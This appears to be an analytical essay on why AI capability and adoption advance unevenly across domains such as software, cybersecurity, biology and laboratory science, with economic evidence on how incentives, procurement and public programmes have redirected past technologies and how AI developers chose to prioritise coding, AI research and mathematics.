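AI's cyberattack skills have improved nearly as fast as its software skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software. Two later models, Claude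 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the cyber trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. A developer that improves a model's coding can therefore expect its attack skills to improve too, which supports the view that the order in cybersecurity depends on who gets access.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds equally to its difficulty. They found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other domains behave like software, which is far from certain, a domain where AI's time horizon is stuck at a few minutes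 could look hopeless and then catch up quickly.

The measured domains are also unrepresentative. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. The true spread between domains is probably wider than the measured spread.

### Why some domains lag

Much of the unevenness comes from how easily people can check the work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Wei's 2025 "verifier's rule" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but a researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that proving a solution works in biology, chemistry or drug discovery can take months or years in the laboratory.

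The ease of checking benchmark tasks also distorts the measurements. Benchmark designers almost always choose tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and METR notes that this makes the tasks easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, measured performance was substantially lower.

Data also matter. Programmers have published a vast amount of code, but few laboratories record what goes wrong in experiments in a form a model could learn from. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that data for simulating larger and more complex experiments are hard to get. Automated laboratories could produce more, but they can be prohibitively expensive. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories mostly handle some chemistry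 experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Domains also differ in how many errors they can tolerate, and a model's time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. On METR's original software tasks, the $\beta$ in its curve averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The last figure is extrapolated from the curve, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. The same model can therefore be ready for long jobs where someone can discard the failures, but not for short ones where a failure injures a patient.

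Tasks that AI can do may still be hard to hand over to it. Epoch AI observes that many tasks lasting ten minutes or an hour remain unautomated, partly because they are bundled with other tasks and difficult to separate. For example, a nurse might spend ten minutes updating a record while also talking to the patient and noticing that the patient looks worse than yesterday, so a model that wrote the record would not free up those ten minutes.

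### Whether a benchmark directs effort

Evaluations might help AI transform a domain sooner, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, is a natural case to examine. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

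Publishing the test may have caused the progress, because a test with checkable answers gives researchers a target and companies a score to announce. The negative weight of Tier 4 in Epoch's second component offers some support for this. It suggests that ability in advanced mathematics did not simply rise with everything else, and that some developers put more effort into it than others.

But computer use, cyberattack skills and long software tasks also improved rapidly around the same time, so much of the rise would probably have happened anyway. The choice of which benchmarks to build may also contribute. METR thinks it plausible that people tend to build them in domains where progress is likely in the following months. If so, scores would rise quickly after publication even if no developer looked at the test.

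The FrontierMath scores can't separate these explanations, because we can't observe how models would have progressed without the benchmark. A funder could help separate them by listing twenty similar scientific problems, commissioning a test for each, publishing ten chosen at random and keeping the others secret. If models later did better on the published ten, and also on fresh questions about the same problems, then publishing the tests would have directed effort toward those problems. A good benchmark plausibly speeds up AI progress in its domain, but the size of the effect is unknown until somebody tries this.

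### A general model in a specialist domain

Specialised biology models have usually done protein design. In November, OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound.

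An 11% success rate, which would be useless in surgery, is useful in protein design as long as testing is affordable, because a laboratory can test a hundred designs and keep the eleven that work.

The result suggests that it is harder to advance domains one at a time. If general models can take up specialist biology, a developer may advance that domain without having decided to, and the filters in the training experiments would have to counteract this. The inference is weakened by the role of specialised models, which helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general model did not do all the work. The tests also don't measure how much of the skill came from general reasoning and how much from biological training data, which is where the deep and contingent readings differ.

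### Who uses AI, and for what

AI's ability in a domain is a poor guide to how much it is used there. Official business surveys measure use across the whole economy but collect very little information from each firm. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports, from a Census Bureau survey, that the share of US firms using AI in early 2024 ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in information, the sector that includes software and media. These levels are long out of date. The survey counted a firm that had tried AI once in the past two weeks the same as one that had reorganised around it, so it measured availability and first use much better than changes in how firms work.

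AI companies' own records, by contrast, show in detail what people do with one product but don't cover people who use another product or none. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) sorted about 207,000 research sessions by field and task. The table compares the share of sessions with the share of researchers or research time, using figures from *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

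| Field or task | Share of researchers or research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (field) | 4.3% | 11.9% | 32.7% |
| AI and machine learning (subfield) | 1.2% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Data analysis (task) | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication (task) | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering (task) | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

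AI researchers account for nearly 13 times as many Claude Code sessions as expected from their numbers, while chemists and medical researchers use Claude less than expected. This is close to the order that the strategic arguments warn about, with AI research adopting AI early and the laboratory sciences, which would produce vaccines, adopting it late.

The study also used a language model to score how well AI could in theory do each research task. The highest-scoring fifth of tasks got two to four times as much use as the time researchers spend on them would suggest, while the lowest fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none. In a survey, 528 researchers ranked generating ideas and gathering data as most important, but they used Claude relatively little for either. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws the same contrast between what AI does well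 and what scientists find hardest.

The sessions came from individual subscriptions in August and September 2026, so they leave out hospitals and companies that buy AI for their staff. A language model sorted the sessions by field and task. When Anthropic tested it on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time, so the results for broad fields are more reliable than those for specific tasks.

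OpenAI's data show the same general pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. People who sign up for such a plan are presumably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence of what scientists use AI for than of how many use it.

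### The bottleneck moves to testing

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied how speeding up part of the work with AI affects the rest. They combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

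About 44% of respondents said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time they saved checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. But the finding makes sense because AI helps little with gathering data, which takes 28.6% of research time in Anthropic's comparison. If AI doubled the speed of everything else, research would go about 1.6 times as fast. If everything else took no time, research would still go only 3.5 times as fast. These figures assume that the stages happen one after another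 and that all data gathering is physical, though a model can collect data online.

The limit is much looser in fields with little physical work. In Anthropic's scenarios, which it presents as the results of chosen assumptions rather than forecasts, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step multiplies it by up to 15 or 16. Without intervention, these fields would pull further ahead of the laboratory sciences as models improve.

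Software has run into the same problem with code review. Better models may eventually do that review, but they can't make cells grow faster. A funder who wants AI to transform medicine sooner may therefore achieve more by paying for laboratories and trials than for another model. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

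### AI as a normal technology

Much of this fits *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people, organisations and institutions adapt slowly, whatever models can do. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because safety limits how fast anyone can hand that work to AI.

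Coding is the hardest case for this view, because AI's share of Google's new code jumped within months, not decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that coding is mostly not safety-critical and that the people adopting the tools often build them too. They could also point out that output and employment in the firms Chen and Stratton studied did not change in proportion to coding productivity. The second reply is better because it distinguishes the very fast spread of AI use from the slower changes that result from it.

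In Anthropic's data on scientists, a good part of the pattern of use follows what AI can do. For example, a chemist couldn't use Claude to run a reaction even with permission, because Claude can't physically handle a flask. This fits less neatly with the idea that institutions set the pace, which implies that rules and habits should explain who uses AI.

A fairer test would compare tasks that AI does equally well but that rules treat differently, such as analysing anonymous survey data and analysing patients' records. Anthropic's catalogue of research tasks lists the regulatory constraints on each one, so it could be used for this comparison. Without it, low use in medicine has at least three possible explanations, each calling for a different response: the models aren't good enough, the work is physical, or hospitals forbid it.

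New York's pause on AI for younger pupils is a clear case of an institution controlling the pace of adoption, since the models can already do the work. Progress in laboratory science seems limited more by physical constraints, which would remain even if every regulator approved AI. The normal-technology view seems right about the gap between use and change, and probably about patient care, but it is less good at explaining which scientists adopted the tools first. Where that view holds, institutions have more control over the order than developers do. A developer that doubles a model's score on medical questions may not speed up its use in hospitals at all if the hospitals are waiting for a rule about who is liable for its mistakes.

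## Evidence from past attempts to redirect technology

In 1986 the United States shifted responsibility for compensating people injured by childhood vaccines from manufacturers to a government fund, financed by a tax on the vaccines. Manufacturers no longer had to fear expensive lawsuits. The aim was to keep existing vaccines on the market, but the change also made it more profitable to develop better ones, and companies soon started more trials of vaccines against some of the diseases covered.

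Economists have studied a number of cases in which a price, rule or grant changed and they could count the inventions that followed. Almost none involve AI, but they show how strongly inventors respond to the tools governments would use to steer it.

### Directed technical change

*Directed technical change* is the idea that incentives affect what people invent as well as how much. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) traces it to the economist John Hicks, who noted in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If fuel prices rise, an engineer who would have made a car faster may make it more fuel-efficient instead.

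Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, give a simple model for drugs. Let $\pi$ be the yearly profit from owning the best drug for some disease, $r$ the interest rate, and $\delta$ the rate at which a dollar of research produces a better drug. If better drugs arrive at the rate $n$ per year, owning the best one is worth $\pi/(r+n)$, because a rival will eventually replace it. Companies keep adding research until a dollar of it is worth exactly a dollar, which gives

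$$\frac{\delta\pi}{r+n}=1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\delta\pi-r.$$

If $\delta\pi$ is 0.15 and the interest rate is 5%, a better drug arrives every 10 years on average. Growing the market by 10% shortens that to 8.7 years. But if the science is so hard that $\delta\pi$ is only 0.03, nobody does any research until the market has grown by two-thirds. The same incentive can therefore speed up research in one domain and have no effect in another where the science is too hard.

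### Larger markets and new drugs

It is hard to test whether large markets lead to more new drugs, because good drugs also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using the ageing of the American baby boom generation, which changed the number of likely customers for each type of drug for reasons unrelated to science. As the baby boomers reached middle age, fewer new drugs appeared for conditions of the young and more for conditions of the middle-aged.

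A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also seem to have risen by about 4% for each 1% increase, so new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales, which makes the size of the effect more plausible. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response, with a 10% larger expected market leading to only 2.3% more innovation. It estimated that supporting one new chemical entity takes an average of $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

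The direction of the effect seems well established, but under the later estimate a government might have to pay four times as much for the same number of extra drugs. Timing is also a problem. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that companies respond to changes in their markets 10 to 20 years ahead. They can do this because the ageing of a generation is predictable, but nobody can forecast the market for an AI product that far ahead.

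### Vaccine policies and promised markets

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied the 1986 liability rule and two policies that each enlarged the market for a vaccine. In 1991 US health authorities recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. The three policies affected vaccines against six diseases. Because vaccine research was growing in general, Finkelstein compared trials of new vaccines against these diseases with trials for diseases the policies didn't affect.

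The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials of vaccines. The increase began after about a year and lasted until the data ended in 1999. Each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents of extra annual investment.

However, Finkelstein found no effect on patents or on new preclinical trials, which test vaccines in animals. The data on these earlier stages are poorer, so the study may have missed an effect. But the results suggest that companies mostly moved forward with vaccines they could already make, and did little additional basic research. For most of the diseases, Finkelstein estimates that the new work only took sales from existing vaccines without benefiting society, although the waste was small. In one case, new vaccines brought more benefit than getting more people to take the old one.

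An *advance market commitment* uses the same incentive deliberately. Donors promise in advance to buy a product that meets certain requirements, so companies that succeed have a guaranteed market and donors pay nothing if everyone fails. Finkelstein cites theoretical work by the economist Michael Kremer suggesting that a larger expected market may do more than research subsidies to encourage development of a particular vaccine.

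In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion into such a commitment to supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers already had suitable vaccines on sale or in late development, so the commitment mainly tested whether a promised market would get companies to build enough capacity and supply poor countries, not whether it would get them to invent a vaccine. It had no control group, so we can't say exactly how much sooner it got vaccines to children. Finkelstein's results suggest that a similar promise would work best for an AI tool that developers can nearly build already.

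### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Energy offers a better test of relative timing, because clean and dirty technologies compete for the same engineers. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears, an American retailer, became much cheaper but not much more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, its efficiency improved a lot while its cost changed little. Using US patents from 1970 to 1994, Popp found in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both led to more energy-saving inventions.

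In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) found that car companies facing higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies sell in different places, so a tax rise in Japan affects Toyota more than General Motors. The economists could therefore compare companies facing different fuel prices in the same year.

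ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019), a summary by a US technology think tank, cites a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and reduced dirty innovation by 6%. An incentive can have a strong effect like this and still leave dirty innovation ahead. A hypothetical company that files 100 dirty patents and 20 clean ones a year would file 94 and 22 after such a rise, so dirty patents would still be more than four times as common. If each further rise had the same effect, fuel prices would have to reach about 2.7 times their original level before clean patents caught up.

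Past inventions can make technology harder or easier to redirect. Aghion and colleagues found that companies with many patents in either dirty or clean technology tended to keep patenting the same kind. Inventors also followed what other companies in their country were working on. At least for cars, this supports Fist and colleagues in their disagreement with Dafoe about path dependence. If early work makes later work in the same direction more attractive, a temporary push can have lasting effects, but a government that waits will need a bigger push.

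Besides prices, public attitudes and competition can influence which technologies companies develop. Aghion and co-authors also studied 8,562 companies in the car sector that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Companies more exposed to pro-environmental public attitudes were more likely to innovate in clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Realistic increases in environmental concern and competition could together match the effect of a major rise in fuel prices.

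All of these studies except the one on air conditioners count patents, and most patents have little commercial value. Popp's review also covers adoption, which depends on other factors. In one study it describes, higher energy prices led builders to put more insulation in new homes, but installation costs had a larger effect. Popp also suggests that a burst of research may not last, because the easiest discoveries in a field come first.

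### When money fails to move scientists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites scientists to apply. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) examined whether this funding changes what scientists study. Some applicants with equally good proposals had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. By comparing them, Myers could separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant.

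Applicants who won NIH funding published more than those who lost, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a lasting change of direction would probably cost much more.

Even a partial change of topic is expensive. Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to take on a project that differs by 30% from their earlier work, which is more than the NIH offers under any of its common grants. Scientists respond to money, but far more to how close a topic is to what they already do. According to the American Economic Association's research summary *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for closeness was about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

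Targeted grants may still more than make up for their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them (Myers, *The Elasticity of Science*, 2020). But Azoulay, Li and colleagues found in *Public R&D Investment and Private Sector Patenting* (2019) that about half of the patents resulting from extra NIH money are for diseases other than the intended one. This benefits medicine as a whole, but it is a problem for a funder who wants progress on one disease first.

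### Chinese police contracts and facial recognition

The study closest to AI concerns China, where the government changed what companies developed while buying facial-recognition software for its police. Such software is trained on huge numbers of facial images, and Chinese police forces have more of these than any company. A 2018 contract from Heilongjiang Province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million of them. A company that wins such a contract can train its software on the images and then use what it has learned in products for other customers, such as a system that tracks shoppers in a store.

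Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and collected official registration records for new software. They then used a neural network to sort the software by intended customer.

Comparing firms with and without contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose firms that are already doing well. So the economists looked at 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency. They called 387 of these first contracts *data-rich*, because the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the other 532 *data-scarce*.

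The method, called *triple differences*, compares each firm before and after its contract and then compares the two groups of firms. In a hypothetical example, firms with data-scarce contracts go from 9 products to 14, a gain of 5, and firms with data-rich contracts go from 10 to 17, a gain of 7. The estimated effect of the additional data is therefore 2 products. The comparison removes the effect of anything that all police contracts provide, such as money or prestige.

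The table shows the actual estimates, in products per firm.

| Time since first contract | Rise in commercial products, data-scarce contract | Further commercial products if data-rich | Further government products if data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) than they would have with a data-scarce contract, an increase of about 20% on their earlier output. They also released more software for governments, so their government work didn't crowd out their commercial work.

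The extra data account for only about a quarter of the total rise in commercial products. The rest is weaker evidence that police contracts increase commercial output, because the firms that win them may have been growing anyway.

The comparison isolates the effect of data only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have developed differently anyway. However, Beraja and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' trends before the contracts. The result also held when they controlled for the firms' earlier productivity, the value of the contract and the wealth of the area, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai. It held for firms working outside their home province, where political connections should help less. It also held for subsidiaries whose parent company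 already had a government contract, and which therefore had less to gain in reputation.

The measure of innovation is weaker than the comparison. The economists count new products, not how good or profitable they are, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Sorting errors would usually hide a difference rather than create one, and stricter sorting didn't change the result. Bombardini (2021), discussing an earlier version of the paper in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, called it and a companion study the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important spillovers on commercial AI.

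For anyone using procurement to steer technology, the terms on data may matter as much as the price. Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite images could work in the same way. A health service could let a supplier train on its records, which would speed up medical AI beyond the product it bought. If it instead required the supplier to delete whatever it learned, the health service would get only the product.

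The buyer doesn't fully control how the resulting technology is used. Police demand for surveillance also led to software that shops use to track customers. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2020), an earlier summary of the research, describes a model in which a state's interest in surveillance also promotes AI innovation, possibly at the expense of privacy. Giving data to a few chosen firms can also discourage others from entering the market.

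The study also does not show that the contracts changed the order in which AI transformed different domains. It compares firms within one industry, so some of the gains may have come at the expense of firms with less data. Showing that facial recognition came earlier relative to, say, medical imaging would require comparing whole domains.

### Nuclear weapons

The largest attempts to steer technology each happened only once, so researchers can't run a triple-differences study on them. Fist and colleagues use three of them as evidence that the United States can shape AI. The first is the US effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, and later US administrations worked with allies to keep other countries from building bombs. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity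 by the end of 1964. Fist and colleagues count only two countries that developed nuclear weapons in those years, France and China, and four more since.

The count leaves out South Africa, which built bombs and later dismantled them, and includes France, which had tested its first bomb months before Kennedy spoke. Even with those corrections, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than most experts expected.

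A few governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. But we can't tell from Kennedy's forecast what would have happened without their efforts, because many countries that could have built a bomb may not have wanted one, especially if they had American protection. Secrecy alone did little to stop a determined rival. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

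The policy also came after the first bomb, which the Manhattan Project had sped up, and it limited who else could have one. In the terms used for AI, it affected the availability of the technology rather than the ability to build it in the first place.

Promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology went less well. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, hoped that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Electricity did not become that cheap, even though the government controlled much of the technology and wanted nuclear power to succeed.

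### The human genome

The second precedent is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA. Fist and colleagues argue that it sped up the development of general sequencing tools and put the results in the public domain, which helped prevent companies from getting broad patents on raw genetic sequences. The project also spent about 5% of its resources on ethical, legal and social questions, and that work contributed to rules against genetic discrimination in health insurance.

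Public funders never had full control over the sequencing of the human genome. They paid for much of the sequencing capacity, but in 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish faster than the public project, and the two sides announced drafts together in 2000. Without the public project, the sequence might have arrived only a little later, but Celera used the public data, so the delay might also have been much longer.

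The stronger argument for the Human Genome Project is that it let more people use the sequence. Celera restricted access to some genes through its licence terms until the public project had sequenced them too. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20–30%. The public project therefore probably sped up this later work, even if it did less to speed up the sequencing itself. Opening a scientific dataset for AI training might have a similar effect.

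### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the precedent that most resembles defensive acceleration. The government promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, coordinated its agencies and streamlined regulation. Fist and colleagues credit it with speeding up the development of the first fully approved mRNA vaccine, which took nine months, less than a tenth of the usual time.

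The government controlled several bottlenecks at once, because it could take the financial risk, approve the vaccine and help factories get supplies. But much of the speed came from elsewhere. When the programme started in May 2020, Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership were already testing vaccines in people. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was the first to get full approval, took a large American purchase order but no development money from the programme. Companies in Britain, China and Russia also had vaccines within about a year.

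A vaccine would therefore probably have existed at nearly the same time without Warp Speed. The programme's main achievement was more likely to produce doses earlier and in larger numbers, since companies could build up production before their trials finished. That was very valuable during a pandemic, but Warp Speed doesn't explain the whole difference between nine months of development and the usual ten years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA for decades before the pandemic.

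### What carries over to AI

Fist and colleagues accept that AI differs from all three precedents because it has more uses and can speed up other technologies. The finding that seems most likely to apply to AI is that incentives work best on technologies that are nearly ready. The vaccine policies led to more trials without a visible increase in basic research, and Warp Speed backed vaccines that already existed. A funder who wants AI to transform a domain sooner should probably look for work that models can almost do, or that they can already do but nobody uses them for.

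Response times this long would be a problem with AI, because its ability on software tasks has been doubling about every four months. The three years that the Chinese firms took to show their full gains would cover about nine doublings. A contract that specifies a method may be out of date before the supplier delivers. But a commitment to pay for a result, such as a tool that detects a certain cancer with a given accuracy, leaves developers free to switch to better models as they appear.

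Money may also be less effective at favouring one domain in AI than in drug research. When the market for diabetes drugs grows, most of the extra research goes into diabetes, but a developer that earns more from medical AI may spend the extra revenue on a general model that gets better at medicine, coding and AI research together. This is another reason to pay for laboratories and clinical trials, which are much harder to use for anything else.

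Moving scientists to new topics is expensive because they spend years becoming specialists. An AI model can switch from one disease to another in seconds, so if AI does much of the thinking, a funder may be able to redirect research for far less than $4 million a scientist. But the equipment and the people who run the experiments would remain specialised, and a grant would still have to pay for them to switch.

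The nuclear example is the hardest to repeat, because anyone can download and copy a published AI model, which is impossible with plutonium. Training and running large models requires scarce chips, so governments have some control over who can do it. That control is weaker than control over bomb material, because chips have many ordinary uses and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling.

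## What AI developers and funders have chosen to advance or hold back

Governments usually have to redirect technology by changing what other people find worthwhile. An AI developer can act more directly, because it decides what to train its models on, who may use them and which projects get chips. Several developers have publicly explained such choices, although it is often hard to tell how much difference those choices made.

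### Coding and AI research

OpenAI was selling coding ability before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 it introduced Codex, a model trained on public code, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and six months later its revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Developers had reason enough to put coding first, because customers wanted AI that could program and computers can check programs automatically.

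AI research consists largely of programming, and a company that automates that research may pull away from its rivals. Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal targets: an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them.

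AI now writes about three-quarters of Google's new code and more than 80% of Anthropic's. These shares are a poor measure of AI's research ability, because researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested described an experiment, a second agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) wrote all the code and ran it, and the tested model used the results to design the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

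For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. They did not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Many had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model with that advantage would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123.

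This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. The trends can differ because improvements late in an attempt tend to be small, so a slightly better researcher can pass an expert's final score many hours earlier. Faster efficiency gains help a company that is short of chips, but the trend in final quality is more relevant to one hoping for discoveries that its staff would never have made.

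The problems were also tidier than real research because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts always had the score. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

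None of the 540 classified model submissions contained an idea that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Of the experts' work, 72% combined known methods and another 20% only tuned them.

It isn't clear that anyone chose this improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that laboratories may not yet be training models for experimental judgement, in which case the improvement came with general ability, and progress could get even faster once that training starts. Putting the recent trend into an existing forecasting model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this a naive extrapolation because real AI research uses far more chips, many at the same time.

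The strategic arguments depend especially on whether AI gets good at safety research before it gets good at making AI more capable. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement in safety research by giving a model 92 pairs of research proposals and asking it to predict which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and models agreed less often. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which suggests the scores are already out of date, and agreeing with experts is a different skill from producing good research. TASTE therefore doesn't show whether AI is better at safety research or at making AI more capable.

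Coding would have come early whatever the laboratories focused on, but their focus probably increased its lead. Epoch AI found in its benchmark data that Anthropic's models are unusually strong at long computer tasks, which is consistent with this. The laboratories' focus is more likely to have changed the position of AI research, moving it up the order. A laboratory that automates its own research is the developer, the user and the employer, so it can skip most of the negotiation over access, liability and working practices that delays AI in a hospital. But AI research shares so many skills with coding that a company that wanted only the coding revenue would have brought it forward too.

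### Mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specially for mathematics. OpenAI therefore didn't have to target mathematics to get this ability, but it did choose to apply it to famous open problems when it could have picked less famous ones or other sciences.

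*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented OpenAI's progress on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI wrote that it worked on them because it wanted to give scientists tools that speed up discovery and was already using open research problems to evaluate models during development. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 for each of the ten but didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

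Rivalry was another reason. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that this settled one of the best-known questions in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money.

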